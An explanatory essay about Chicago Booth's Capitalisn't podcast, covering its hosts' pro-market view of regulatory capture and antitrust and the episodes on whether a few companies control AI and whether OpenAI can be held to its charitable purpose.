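# Capitalisn't, the Chicago Booth podcast, on AI

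## The podcast, its hosts and their view of corporate power

*Capitalisn't* is a podcast about where capitalism works and where it fails. The Stigler Center, a research centre at the University of Chicago's Booth School of Business, produces the show, and the economist Luigi Zingales and the journalist Bethany McLean host it. The show has covered artificial intelligence several times since 2023. The hosts treat AI, much like banks, card networks and social media, as a business whose owners may face too little competition and have too much say over the rules that bind them.

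### The show and the people who make it

In the first episode, released on 4 January 2018, the hosts asked whether Facebook was a monopoly. At launch, Chicago Booth promised two episodes a month, made with its magazine, Chicago Booth Review. Zingales's co-host was then Kate Waldock, a finance professor at Georgetown University. She told the university, in *Waldock Launches Podcast on Capitalism*, that many people inferred socialist or communist leanings from the podcast's title, when "in actuality, we are staunch capitalists".

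McLean replaced Waldock at the start of the second season, on 24 September 2020. She had made her name at *Fortune*, where she questioned the energy company Enron's share price in March 2001, months before the company collapsed. She later became a contributing editor at *Vanity Fair*. In a joint statement for ProMarket (2020), she and Zingales wrote that capitalism is essential to material progress but is failing people, and that the best way to fix it is to expose its problems. They said they had teamed up as a journalist and an economist hoping to keep each other in check, since economists tend to think journalists rely too heavily on anecdote and journalists tend to think economists get lost in their models.

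Zingales is a professor of entrepreneurship and finance at Booth. He became director of the Stigler Center in July 2015 and, according to the International Center for Law & Economics, began refocusing it on the ways special interests distort capitalism. A year later he founded ProMarket, the center's online publication and the podcast's sister project. ProMarket describes its subject as "how competition tends to be subverted by special interests", and it often runs excerpts from books that guests discuss on the show.

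Most episodes last between forty minutes and an hour. The hosts set up a question, interview a guest, and then discuss between themselves whether the guest persuaded them. That closing conversation is the best guide to what Zingales and McLean think. A few episodes have no guest, such as Chicago Booth Review's *2026 Midterms—Promises Versus Economics*, in which the hosts reviewed candidates' economic platforms. Chicago Booth Review publishes transcripts, usually some days after the audio.

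### Pro-market and pro-business

A few terms recur in the hosts' arguments. *Market concentration* is the degree to which a few companies hold most of a market. In a *monopoly* one company dominates, and in an *oligopoly* a few do. A *barrier to entry* is anything that keeps new companies out, such as cost, data or scarce staff. Concentration and barriers often occur together, but a market can have one without the other. For example, the columnist Matthew Yglesias writes in Slow Boring's *Bigger is often better* that ownership of American homes is extremely scattered, yet rents in many places far exceed what the buildings would cost to replace, because local rules restrict new construction.

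The most important distinction for Zingales is between being pro-market and being pro-business. A pro-business government helps existing companies with subsidies, bailouts or protective rules. A pro-market government defends the conditions that let newcomers challenge those companies, and the established companies often resist it. Zingales described this tension in a 2009 essay, *Capitalism After the Crisis*, and the titles of two of his books reflect it: *Saving Capitalism from the Capitalists*, written with Raghuram Rajan, and *A Capitalism for the People*.

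People who draw this distinction can still disagree about how much government is desirable. In December 2024 the investor and columnist Ruchir Sharma argued on the show that "pro-business is not the same as pro-capitalism", and the University of Chicago Podcast Network's notes to *Capitalisn't* referred listeners back to Zingales's essay. But Sharma blamed the state. He counted 3,000 new federal regulations in twenty years and only 20 withdrawn, and compared the Federal Reserve's repeated bailouts to the opioid crisis. Zingales worries at least as much about companies that grow large enough to influence the state.

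That worry goes back to George Stigler, the Chicago economist the center is named after. In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), Stigler argued that industries seek regulation as well as having it imposed on them, because a government can pay subsidies, keep out rivals and hold up prices. Each company in an industry gains a good deal from such favours, while each consumer loses too little to organise against them, so the regulator ends up serving the industry it oversees. Economists call this *regulatory capture*. Stigler's colleague Sam Peltzman later added that politicians also need votes, so they rarely give an industry everything it wants.

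Many of Stigler's readers concluded that there should be less regulation. Zingales also concludes that governments should worry about corporate size, since large companies are best placed to capture their regulators. He has applied the theory to antitrust law, which restrains monopolies and harmful mergers. With the legal scholars Filippo Lancieri and Eric Posner, he studied why American enforcement had weakened, using evidence on public demand, Supreme Court nominations and State of the Union speeches. In *Antitrust-Isn't*, the *Capitalisn't* episode on the paper, he presents their finding that special interests caused the decline. Others usually blame the Chicago School, the economists who taught courts to judge companies mainly by their effect on prices. Zingales is a Chicago professor and was presenting on his own show a finding that largely clears the Chicago School, which is a reason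 for some caution. If the finding is right, though, economic arguments did not cause the decline, so better ones will not be enough to reverse it.

### The argument over stadium beer

The show has also hosted critics of this programme. In *Why Matthew Yglesias Is Skeptical Of Anti-Monopoly Policies* (2025), released on 4 December, Yglesias criticised *neo-Brandeisian antitrust*. This school, named after the Supreme Court justice Louis Brandeis, judges corporate size by its effects on power and competition, and not only on prices. Its best-known members are Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden, and the law professor Tim Wu. Precedent favours the opposing tradition. The Monopoly Problem (2026), in *Antitrust Populism*, reports that the Supreme Court has stated consumer-focused goals for antitrust more than 70 times since 1911 and has repeatedly held that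 "mere size" is no offence.

The quarrel began with a report that Khan wanted to cap beer prices at New York City's stadiums. She was then helping to lead the transition team of the city's mayor-elect, Zohran Mamdani. Yglesias objected that tickets and beer are complementary goods, meaning that people buy them together and the price of one affects demand for the other.

Suppose a ticket costs $60 and a typical fan buys two beers at $15 each, which cost the stadium $5 each to serve. The fan spends $90, and the stadium makes $20 on the beer. If the city caps beer at $8, the two beers cost the fan $16 and the stadium makes only $6 on them. But the fan is still willing to spend $90, so the stadium can raise the ticket to $74 and recover the lost $14. The fan who buys beer is no better off, and a fan who doesn't drink pays $14 more. Yglesias added that profitable beer gives the stadium a reason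 to keep tickets cheap and fill the stands, because an empty seat means lost beer sales as well as a lost ticket sale. A cap weakens that reason. It may also lead to smaller cups and longer queues.

Zingales told Yglesias that he sounded like a Chicago economist of about 1970. Yglesias's calculation assumes that fans add up the full cost of the afternoon before buying a ticket, but behavioural economists have found that people often do not. Zingales gave the example of the overpriced hotel minibar. He also doubted that textbook economics suits a heavily subsidised stadium with little competition. These are fair points about who gains and loses, but they do not show that the cap would make a day out cheaper. Even if fans ignore the price of beer when they book, a stadium that loses beer profits still has reason to charge more for tickets. The better argument for the cap is that fans would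 see more of the true price before they buy a ticket.

Neither man cared much about beer. Yglesias complained that a movement which began by asking regulators to look beyond prices was now presenting itself as a cure for high prices, without doing the calculations. He also doubted that competition was the right remedy for the harms of social media. He objects to YouTube because the product is "too good", and more rivals competing for children's attention would not reassure him as a parent. He did agree with the other side that promises of good behaviour from merging companies are hard to enforce, and that network effects, where a service improves as more people use it, make Google and Facebook very hard to challenge.

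Yglesias also conceded a point on innovation. He had cited work by the economist Philippe Aghion suggesting that innovation peaks a little short of perfect competition, so some monopoly power is beneficial. Zingales pointed out that the peak corresponds to a markup of only about 5 percent, and that the big technology companies earn far more. Yglesias agreed that the paper, read literally, supports more competition.

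Zingales's main reply was that consolidated industries can capture the regulatory process even if they "remain price-efficient", in the words of the show's notes on the European Corporate Governance Institute (ECGI) site. He described two ways this can happen.

He took the first from the economist Mancur Olson. Lobbying for a favourable rule benefits every company in an industry, including those that paid nothing, so small companies leave the lobbying to others. Suppose a rule is worth $100 million to an industry and the lobbying costs $10 million. A company with 60 percent of the market would gain $60 million and would pay for the lobbying itself, while one with 5 percent would gain only $5 million and would not.

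The second mechanism concerns information, and it works even on honest legislators. Members of Congress can compare competing accounts when an industry has many companies with different interests, but they hear only one account when the industry is consolidated. Zingales gave the example of the bankruptcy reform that American banks sought in 2003. He recalled that Senator Chuck Grassley felt "steamrolled" because the banks had merged heavily since the previous reform in 1978 and now arrived with a single position paper. The mechanism is plausible, although Grassley is an odd example because he sponsored the version that Congress passed in 2005.

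Yglesias gave two counterexamples to the theory that concentration makes an industry politically powerful. Car dealers are scattered across the country but powerful in Congress, because there is one in every member's district. Beer is taxed more heavily than wine, although brewing is the more concentrated business. After Yglesias had left, McLean answered that the dealers all want the same thing, so their fragmentation is only superficial. That explains the dealers' success but weakens the theory, because if shared interests are enough, an industry does not need to be concentrated to be powerful. Zingales then made a narrower claim, that among industries with equal numbers of voters behind them, the more concentrated one has more money and more reason to lobby. That claim is probably right, and it is compatible with what Yglesias said about beer. Neither side offered more than examples, and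 how much concentration adds to political power remains an empirical question.

Afterward, McLean said Yglesias had convinced her "more than a little bit" about antitrust and big tech, while Zingales said he was not convinced at all. Yglesias has since argued in *How to fight monopoly* (2026) that the real problem is barriers to entry, noting that mergers have left Hollywood more concentrated than ever while the film industry is having its healthiest year in a long time. One good year at the box office is weak evidence, and it does not address Zingales's concern about influence in Washington.

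### Who gets invited

The guest list leans towards critics of corporate power. Wu, Khan and the writer Cory Doctorow have all appeared, and in September 2026 the economist Mariana Mazzucato argued for reshaping markets around the common good. As a rough measure of the tilt, the University of Chicago Podcast Network's *Capitalisn't* listing presents only one of the fourteen guests between 15 January and 28 May 2026, the Booth professor Steve Kaplan, as a staunch defender of the free market. Several others discussed employers' power over wages, the harms of betting apps or Elon Musk's designs on the state.

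Sceptics of intervention also appear on the show, sometimes for a full episode. In January 2021 Chicago Booth Review's *Antitrust and Big Tech* featured both Robert Topel, an expert witness for Microsoft in its antitrust trial, and David Boies, who had represented the government. Glenn Hubbard, a Columbia economist, appeared in a 2022 episode that Chicago Booth Review titled *A Defense of the Neoliberal Order*. The former senator Phil Gramm argued on the show that economists measure American inequality wrongly. The hosts therefore have their views tested, but the show's guests as a whole do not reflect the balance of opinion among economists.

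### The episodes on AI

The guests on AI have mostly been economists and historians, and none of those listed below works for a company that builds AI models. Several doubt the industry's claims or its finances. The Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argued in *What Everyone's Getting Wrong About AI* that capitalism's incentives push hype faster than the technology can deliver. The economic historian Joel Mokyr, a Nobel laureate, told the hosts in Chicago Booth Review's *What a Nobel Laureate Fears More than AI* that AI investment looks like a bubble and that society should move faster anyway. Other guests have discussed regulation in *Can AI Even Be Regulated?*, employment in *The One Thing That Could Decide If AI Takes Your Job*, and trust in *You Can't Buy Trust*.

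The table gives release dates except where it marks a date as Chicago Booth Review's posting date, which can be later. For example, the Wu episode came out on 20 November 2025, and Chicago Booth Review posted it on 2 December.

| Date | Episode | Guest and question |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | *Who Controls AI?* | Sendhil Mullainathan, economist: is AI really intelligent, and is a profit motive always bad? |
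| 10 October 2024 | *Mailbag: UBI, AI, and Does Luigi Believe in "Free Time"?* | Listeners' questions: does AI require a rethinking of economics? |
| 13 February 2025 | *Can AI Even Be Regulated?* | What do Musk's bid for OpenAI and the cheap Chinese model DeepSeek mean for the control of AI? |
| Autumn 2025 | *What Everyone's Getting Wrong About AI* | Arvind Narayanan, computer scientist: is AI a revolution, a bubble or both? |
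| 12 March 2026 | *Why Human Progress Is Not Inevitable* | Carl Frey, Oxford professor: can entrenched companies and institutions stall technological progress? |
| 28 May 2026 | *You Can't Buy Trust* | Jimmy Wales, co-founder of Wikipedia: can AI establish what is true without human correction? |
| 2026 | *The One Thing That Could Decide If AI Takes Your Job* | Luis Garicano, economist: which jobs are too messy for AI to take over? |
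| 29 October 2026 (posted) | *2026 Midterms—Promises Versus Economics* | Hosts only: would candidates' pledges, including a pause on AI data centres, lower the cost of living? |
| 10 November 2026 (posted) | *What a Nobel Laureate Fears More than AI* | Joel Mokyr, economic historian: can today's institutions sustain innovation? |

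## Do a few companies control AI?

The hosts first took up this question soon after OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, fired and rehired its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. Their guest on *Who Controls AI?* was Sendhil Mullainathan, an economist then at Chicago with Zingales and now at MIT. Mullainathan thought a great many people would soon be able to build powerful AI, while Zingales thought a handful of companies would dominate it. In February 2025 the hosts reissued the conversation in *Can AI Even Be Regulated?* because Zingales had decided Mullainathan was right.

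The answer affects what governments can usefully do. If a few companies control AI, a government can put public-interest directors on their boards or change the rules on when their staff may leave for a rival. Mullainathan agreed that this would make the problem more manageable. But he thought that even if OpenAI behaved perfectly, developers elsewhere, including in China and Iran, could still run their own models.

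### A free-for-all or an oligopoly

Mullainathan's case rested mainly on cost. Zingales had compared AI with Enrico Fermi's first controlled nuclear reaction. Mullainathan replied that enriching uranium is expensive, whereas training a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, kept getting cheaper. He ran through possible costs from $100,000 upward and said even $50 million was "not a lot of money". The computing needed to match what OpenAI had done a year earlier already cost far less. A better nuclear comparison, he said, would be a world in which anyone could buy and enrich uranium for $10,000.

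Mullainathan also thought the free models anyone could download were closer to ChatGPT than they looked. Many of these are *open-weight models*, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that others can run and adapt them. OpenAI did a lot of extra work to make its language model's answers appeal to ordinary users, and the open developers mostly did not, so a user comparing the two might mistake more appealing answers for a better underlying model. He also distrusted the leading companies' own accounts, since they gain financially from seeming to be the only ones that matter. He thought the best argument against his view was that OpenAI might have training data nobody else could get.

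Zingales agreed that OpenAI was not a monopolist, but he considered the market an oligopoly and expected the few people running it to have "a disproportionate amount of influence on the future of humankind". In a perfectly competitive market, he said, OpenAI could have stayed a nonprofit and would not have needed $13 billion from Microsoft. It could also have replaced the some 600 employees who threatened to leave with Altman.

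The point about Microsoft is partly persuasive, since few companies can raise billions of dollars to keep up with a rival. But airlines also need a lot of capital and still compete hard. A need for capital keeps newcomers out only if investors refuse to fund them. The threatened walkout is weaker evidence, because it shows that good AI researchers were scarce, which gives power to the researchers more than to their employer. Zingales himself noted, crediting the economist Oliver Hart, that California does not enforce noncompete agreements, so Altman and his staff were free to join a competitor. They were also free to start one, as former OpenAI employees had done in 2021 when they founded Anthropic, now one of OpenAI's strongest rivals.

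### DeepSeek and Zingales's change of mind

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek announced that its model matched OpenAI's performance at a fraction of the cost, and American technology shares fell sharply. This settled the question of barriers to entry for Zingales. "I think he was right, and I was wrong," he told McLean.

He also mentioned Mistral, a French company whose models seemed very good. As he understood it, Mistral had used OpenAI's models to train its own, which made training much cheaper. In this technique, called *distillation*, a new model learns to reproduce an existing model's answers, so its developer needs less data and fewer experiments. If followers can do this, the argument about exclusive training data is weaker, because they can learn from a leader's answers without seeing the data behind them. Zingales contrasted AI with internet search, where Microsoft's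 Bing never came close to copying Google.

McLean was not so sure, and asked whether DeepSeek and Mistral could "leapfrog" OpenAI or only catch up with what it had already done. In that case, real advances would still have to come from OpenAI. Zingales answered that regulation would be difficult either way, since a government that restricted American AI would soon find a similar product coming from Europe, China or India. McLean then pointed out that a much cheaper model, even if it were a step behind, would change pricing across the industry.

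How much cheap imitation affects prices depends on the job. Suppose the best model does a job worth $100 to a business. A follower charges $5 for a model that does the job nearly as well, producing work worth $90. The business gains $85 by using the follower, so the leader cannot charge more than $15. But if the follower's model cannot do the job at all, the leader can charge up to $100 unless another leading company offers a lower price. Cheap imitation therefore helps customers with routine work much more than those who need the best model available.

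McLean was also puzzled by the big technology companies' spending plans, which were about double what the market expected. If DeepSeek had shown how to build AI for less, those plans should have shrunk. Zingales thought companies were spending more because their rivals were getting closer. He traced the issue back to the economist Joseph Schumpeter and the question of whether companies innovate because they hope for future profits or because they fear losing the profits they have. McLean replied that this made sense for companies building models but not for those merely using them, and she thought the users accounted for most of the spending.

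A simpler explanation covers both groups. When something gets cheaper, people may buy so much more of it that they spend more in total. If the cost of a task falls by 80 percent and businesses run ten times as many tasks, their bill doubles. William Blair's *China's Open Weight Challenge and the Future of AI Economics* (2026) similarly suggests that falling costs of *inference* (running a trained model) could speed up adoption. So rising budgets do not show that Mullainathan was wrong about costs, but they do raise the question of who can afford the computers.

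### Is OpenAI the next Google?

Two months later, in Capitalisn't's *Profit or Purpose?* (2025), Zingales suggested that ChatGPT was becoming the new Google in its influence over information. Users cannot see how ChatGPT arrives at its answers, and OpenAI could in theory leave a critical journalist's work out of them, though he admitted that this was a conspiracy theory.

McLean thought the comparison failed because the businesses were so different. Google was enormously profitable, whereas a review she had read found that even OpenAI's most expensive subscriptions did not cover their costs. OpenAI also lacked a *moat*, a lasting advantage that protects a company from competitors. Without one, OpenAI was less likely to become a monopoly, but in her view it might also be "scarier and uglier". She said that companies desperate for profits in a fiercely competitive field too often end up in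 a race to the bottom.

Zingales conceded the point about the business, but his worry about information still applies, because a company can influence what people read even if it loses money on every reader.

McLean's claim about desperate competition is harder to judge. Her best support came from the episode's guest, the nonprofit-law expert Rose Chan Loui, who had heard from former OpenAI employees that the company skipped safety protocols in the race to build more advanced AI. This is second-hand, but it is what we would expect if McLean is right. But Zingales had told Mullainathan that Facebook, which was making a lot of money, gave no weight to its effects on teenage girls or on persecuted minorities in Myanmar. If he is right about Facebook, high profits do not make a company careful, and a monopoly that can afford to slow down for safety may see no reason to.

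### Lessons from Big Tech

Other guests have described power that does not depend on having the best product. In Capitalisn't's *Are Big Tech's Regulators 'Cowards'?* (2025), Tim Wu discussed *extraction*, his term for a platform that everyone has to use taking money from them without giving value in return. For example, Amazon charges sellers to appear at the top of its search results, which Wu says makes the search worse for both buyers and sellers. He put the revenue at $57 billion a year, although the episode description gives $37 billion. Introducing him, McLean said that people might come to rely on AI emotionally, which would make leaving a platform even harder.

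Wu's own remarks about AI mostly concerned Google. AI could replace the search engine that earns most of Google's money, and he compared the company to Kronos, the Greek god who tried to eat his children before they could overthrow him. He thought the most important question about the government's antitrust case was whether it would stop Google from forcing its Gemini models on everyone who uses its other products. If Google could do that, it would matter little how cheaply a rival could build an equally good model. Wu also believed that, without antitrust scrutiny, a larger company would have tried to buy OpenAI.

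At the end of the episode, the hosts discussed a judge's decision to dismiss the Federal Trade Commission's case against Meta, Facebook's owner. TikTok's rapid entry into the market had impressed the judge but not Zingales, even though he had taken DeepSeek's arrival as proof of low barriers to entry in AI. In an experiment that Meta's side had used in its defence, more than half of the people who accepted money to stay off Facebook did not switch to another social network. This suggested to Zingales that Facebook had no close substitute. I think his two positions are consistent, since DeepSeek offered a close substitute for ChatGPT. Network effects also matter less for chatbots. Zingales cannot leave WhatsApp because his high-school friends are all on it, but people don't need their friends to use the same chatbot.

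Customers can still face *switching costs*, meaning whatever they lose or pay by moving to a competitor. These are central to Cory Doctorow's argument about "enshittification", a word he coined for the way platforms serve their users well at first and then make the service worse to extract more money for shareholders. According to ECGI's summary of the episode, *How to Stop Ensh\*ttification Before It Kills the Internet*, Doctorow thinks users stay because of these costs and because the competitors have gone. Newcomers used to get around switching costs through *interoperability*, which lets one company's product work with another's, but he argues that intellectual-property law now often prevents it. With AI, switching is likely to get harder as a chatbot stores more about its user, or as a business builds more of its work around one model.

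Doctorow also worries about what AI does to workers. Writers on automation sometimes call a person helped by a machine a "centaur". Doctorow's "reverse centaur" is a person who has to help the machine by correcting its errors. He has since written a book about the idea. Ethics Unwrapped's *Enshittification Comes for AI* recommends the book as an accessible introduction but notes that it does not settle the debates. More competition among AI companies would do little for reverse centaurs, because their employers hold the power over them.

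Lina Khan raised *algorithmic collusion* when she spoke to Capitalisn't in May 2025. If most of the landlords in a city share their data with the same pricing software and charge the rents it recommends, rents could rise together without the landlords talking to each other. A market with hundreds of landlords can therefore have the problems of an oligopoly if they all rely on one supplier. Plaintiffs have alleged this kind of collusion in suits against the software company RealPage, and others have brought similar suits over hotel prices. Defendants argue that the software only makes recommendations, and Khan thought Congress would need to step in.

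Khan was also sceptical of the argument that America should protect its largest technology companies so they can beat foreign ones. AT&T's defenders made a similar national-security argument in the 1950s. By contrast, she said, the government's later case against Microsoft left room for Google, Facebook and Amazon to grow.

Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, worries more about democracy than prices. *Can Democracy Coexist with Big Tech?* (Capitalisn't, 2024) describes her argument that a "tech coup" is under way, in which companies gain power at the public's expense through products such as spyware, microchips and facial recognition. She includes small companies as well as Big Tech, so breaking up the largest companies would not be enough to address her concern.

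The show has also covered the politics of the industry's leaders. In April 2025 the hosts discussed the "Dark Enlightenment", a philosophy of replacing liberal democracies with small states run by chief executives, which has admirers in Silicon Valley. According to the University of Chicago Podcast Network, the historian Quinn Slobodian argued in May 2026 that Elon Musk wants to make the state a dependent client more than he wants to escape it. If Slobodian is right, the number of AI companies matters less than whether the government can do without any one of them.

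### How much does cheap imitation limit power?

In April 2025, McLean asked on Capitalisn't why it matters whether China builds the most advanced AI first if an American company can copy it "two seconds behind". Mullainathan's view implies that it matters little. Zingales's original view makes more sense if the lead lasts long enough to be useful, or if the leaders also control the computers and access to customers.

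By late 2026 the strongest public models came from three companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first in November. Companies other than OpenAI do take the lead, which answers McLean's question about leapfrogging. But the ones that have done so are very well funded, unlike the labs with "a modest amount of money" that Mullainathan had in mind.

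The best open-weight models are Chinese and some months behind the leading models. That gap is much smaller than one would expect if OpenAI's training data were irreplaceable. William Blair's analysts say these cheap models are reshaping competition and forcing investors to rethink where the long-term value in AI will be. A delay of a few months hardly matters for most office work, but it can matter a great deal in cyberattack and defence, or in AI research, where the best model may help to build the next one. The leading companies also have stronger models that they have not released, which outsiders cannot distil because they cannot use them. So I think Zingales conceded too much. Mullainathan was right that many developers could get close to the leaders, but an oligopoly still controls the most advanced models.

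Computing capacity looks more concentrated than Mullainathan expected. Reuters reported in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (2026) that the largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds in 2026. That is over twenty times the Microsoft investment that had impressed Zingales. Much of this capacity will run models for customers rather than train new ones, so the figure does not measure the cost of building a competitive model. But open-weight models also need computers to run on, so a business that switches to one may stop paying OpenAI and still rent its computers from Microsoft, Amazon or Google.

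There is less evidence about the route to customers. Users' emotional reliance has not protected Character.AI, a companion service that investors once valued at over $1 billion. It announced bankruptcy in October 2026, after lawsuits over the deaths of users who were minors, and in December a buyer won the platform at auction for a little over $32 million, subject to court approval. The company says the buyer will also get user data, except that of under-18s. So users can become dependent on a company that has very little market power. Wu's concern about Google seems stronger, because Google has a leading model, its own computers and a search engine that people already use.

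In September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the Associated Press reported. They alleged that the companies' leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors. Neither *Capitalisn't* nor ProMarket appears to have discussed the suit.

Zingales said in the Khan episode that when an industry has only three competitors, all in the same town, "the chances of collusion are pretty large". Public statements are weak evidence of an agreement, and if McLean is right about desperate competition, the public might benefit from such an agreement. An agreement among four companies could make a real difference if they are many months ahead of everyone else, but it would achieve little in a market with many close competitors, because the others would carry on.

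## Can OpenAI be held to its charitable purpose?

OpenAI began as a charity, so in principle the law restrains it even where competition does not. A charity must use its assets to pursue a stated public aim, called its *charitable purpose*. Zingales argued in a 2024 article that OpenAI had abandoned its purpose, and in April 2025 he and McLean devoted an episode to whether anyone could still enforce it.

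### From charity to capped profit

Altman, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit. It had no shareholders, and its directors owed the public a *fiduciary duty* (a legal duty to act for someone else or for a stated purpose). Its charitable purpose helped it hire. Rose Chan Loui, who runs a centre on nonprofits at UCLA, told Capitalisn’t that co-founder Greg Brockman offered ten AI researchers jobs for much less than Google or Microsoft would have paid, and nine accepted.

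By 2019, donations could not cover the cost of the research, so OpenAI set up a *capped-profit company* under the nonprofit and moved its researchers there. The earliest investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, so a $10 million stake could return up to $1 billion. If that stake's share of the profits came to $3 billion, the other $2 billion would go to the nonprofit. The nonprofit kept control, and everyone who took equity, including employees, agreed in writing that the mission came first.

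A year later the nonprofit made its purpose more specific. Rob Wiblin read out the new certificate of incorporation on *OpenAI*, a podcast episode from the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours. The certificate bars private gain from the nonprofit's assets and commits the nonprofit to ensuring "that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches people across most intellectual work. Chan Loui had heard that the change was deliberate and followed incidents in which OpenAI had taken risks.

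In November 2023 the board used its control to fire Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid. After most of the staff threatened to leave, he was back within days, and most of the directors who had fired him were gone.

The threat was stronger because California does not enforce noncompete agreements, and Oliver Hart told Zingales that the outcome might have been very different in Washington State, where Microsoft is based. But noncompetes would not have stopped anyone from resigning, and a research company that loses most of its researchers is in trouble wherever they go. The 2019 structure had also given employees equity, so many stood to lose money if the company collapsed.

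In December 2024 the new board proposed turning the company into a *public benefit corporation*, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public benefit alongside shareholders' returns. The nonprofit would become a minority shareholder and give money to health care, education and science. Chan Loui said "It's good PR" when McLean asked her what the new company's commitment to the public would mean.

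### Zingales's case against the change

Zingales had set out his view in *Why Musk Is Right About OpenAI*, which ProMarket published in March 2024, soon after Musk sued the company. He wrote as an economist interested in incentives and offered no opinion on Musk's chances in court. He imagined that Musk had given a charity a $50 million building for a free orphans' school, and the charity had used it for an expensive nursery for wealthy families. Nobody, he argued, would dispute that Musk had been wronged. He warned that if insiders can divert gifts like this, people will give less. Founders of ordinary startups could also raise their first money as tax-deductible donations and switch to profit later, at the taxpayer's expense.

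The comparison makes the case look easier than it is, as Zingales partly acknowledged. Anyone can check whether a building houses a school for orphans. But OpenAI had promised to open-source its technology "when applicable", and the legal scholar Roberto Tallarita pointed out, also in ProMarket, that the board decides when that is. A contract strict enough to remove the board's discretion would make a company in such a fast-moving field impossible to run.

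Zingales did not think a public benefit corporation would have prevented the problem. Its directors have to consider the public benefit, but they decide how much weight to give it, and courts rarely second-guess business decisions unless a director has a conflict of interest. A shareholder who sued to make them put the public first would almost certainly lose. Zingales thought the form worked well while a socially minded founder was in charge, as at the clothing company Patagonia, but not after the founder left or changed their mind.

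In the 2025 episode he asked why new investors needed the nonprofit to give up control, when OpenAI had raised huge sums with the 100-times cap in place. The nonprofit's control costs investors money only if the board stops something profitable because it would be bad for humanity, which is exactly when the public would want the board to have control. He asked Chan Loui whether he was missing something, and she said no.

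But investors might want control for innocent reasons. Zingales wrote in his own article that nonprofits lack the takeovers and shareholder votes that keep ordinary companies efficient. An investor might therefore want protection against an incompetent board or another sudden firing. The argument doesn't prove bad motives, but it does show what the public would lose, because investors who get control for innocent reasons also have it when profit and safety conflict.

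Zingales also saw a use for Musk's $97.4 billion bid for the nonprofit's controlling interest, which Altman rejected in February 2025. A charity must get fair value for assets it gives up, and nobody knew what that value was. The nonprofit had supplied $140 million, the first employees and the original technology, but investors had prior claims on the profits. Leaving aside those claims, Zingales thought the charity should get everything the company was already worth, plus part of any value added by new investment.

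Musk's offer set a floor for the price. Directors who accepted less would have to argue that his bid was not serious or that his ownership would be worse for humanity. McLean wondered whether Musk only wanted to obstruct a competitor, but she was delighted by the bid either way.

### Who can enforce a charity's purpose?

Chan Loui explained that mainly two officials can hold OpenAI to its charitable purpose. Delaware's attorney general oversees the purpose and governance of nonprofits incorporated there, and California's oversees charitable assets in the state, which included nearly all of OpenAI's. Delaware had filed a brief in Musk's lawsuit to tell the court that it was investigating. California had requested documents but declined to join the suit. Chan Loui thought the state might be wary of driving away a company worth $300 billion. Zingales was more suspicious, noting that much of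 OpenAI's promised philanthropy was for California, where voters elect the attorney general.

He then asked what would happen to a director who broke the duty to humanity. The attorney general could remove the director and, Chan Loui thought, choose a replacement. Someone could sue, but insurance would probably pay unless the director had been completely negligent, and by then it might be too late to undo the damage. She agreed that the duty had "no teeth". Zingales wanted the attorney general to replace the directors and make them pay the legal costs themselves.

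Other people struggle to get *standing*, the right to bring a case. Musk was suing as a donor. Zingales suggested that early employees might have a better claim, since they had in effect donated part of their salaries because they believed in the mission. Chan Loui said they might argue misrepresentation. If the attorneys general lack the resources or the will to sue, a court can also let a group with a special interest, such as a foundation concerned with AI safety, sue on the public's behalf, but this is rare.

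Even if someone won, the court would need a remedy that came as close as possible to the original purpose. Chan Loui suggested making the nonprofit fully independent and paying it the full value of its interest. It could then support whichever developer it trusted most, even OpenAI's rival Anthropic. Alternatively, an outside committee with the authority to enforce the purpose could monitor OpenAI. Or the nonprofit could hold a minority of the shares but have extra votes on safety, enough to stop a dangerous project. Ideally, she wanted the nonprofit to keep that power even if it received less money.

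### McLean's objection

McLean suspected that it was already too late for any of this to help. When OpenAI's founders chose a nonprofit, they thought they were far enough ahead to decide how AGI would be developed. That was no longer true. If OpenAI shut down on principle, she said, "it would be a blip", because others would build AGI anyway. Its $300 billion valuation could also disappear if it fell behind. A for-profit OpenAI that kept up with its rivals would at least have some influence, and that might be the best way left to serve the original purpose.

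The certificate supports her position more than either host noticed. Zingales said the mission was to develop safe AI, not to benefit humankind as much as possible. But the certificate makes benefit to humanity the specific purpose and lists safe development among the things the nonprofit "may also" support. A director could honestly conclude that a compromised OpenAI at the front of the field would do humanity more good than a well-governed one that had fallen far behind.

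Zingales relied instead on the OpenAI Charter, a statement of principles. It promised that if another project came close to building AGI safely, OpenAI would stop competing with it and help it. The founders had therefore already considered what to do if they lost the race. McLean's points justify letting OpenAI raise a lot of money, but they do much less to justify removing the nonprofit's control. OpenAI's influence is valuable only if it behaves differently from its competitors, and the nonprofit's control was the main legal reason to expect that it would.

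McLean also doubted that the case would set a precedent, since hardly any charity has hundreds of billions of dollars at stake. Zingales answered that if OpenAI could ignore its purpose, all corporate charters were "just pieces of paper", and that a judge should rule justly whatever the consequences. McLean is right that the sums are unusual, but many hospitals and universities are also nonprofits, and some own assets that investors would be eager to have.

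Zingales expected OpenAI to argue that it had to reach AGI before China. Even if that were true, he said, it would not justify changing the charter: "The last time I checked, the Chinese were part of humanity, too." This is a good answer to anyone who cares only about American advantage. But a director with a duty to humanity could still argue that AGI in the hands of an authoritarian government would be bad for everyone, including people in China.

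Mullainathan had raised a more basic difficulty on Capitalisn't. People disagree about what is good for society, so a nonprofit structure gives power to whoever decides what is good. Zingales thought people agreed much more about serious harms. Both men were interested in letting randomly chosen citizens help with such decisions.

### The verdict against Musk

Musk's case reached a federal jury in Oakland in spring 2026. He had given OpenAI $38 million in its early years and accused Altman and Brockman of turning it into a money-making business without his knowledge. He wanted the court to remove Altman and undo the for-profit structure. On 18 May, after two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors found that he had sued too late. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) notes that the jury was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its verdict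 the same day. Fortune (2026) reported that she dismissed the claims of breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment as "untimely".

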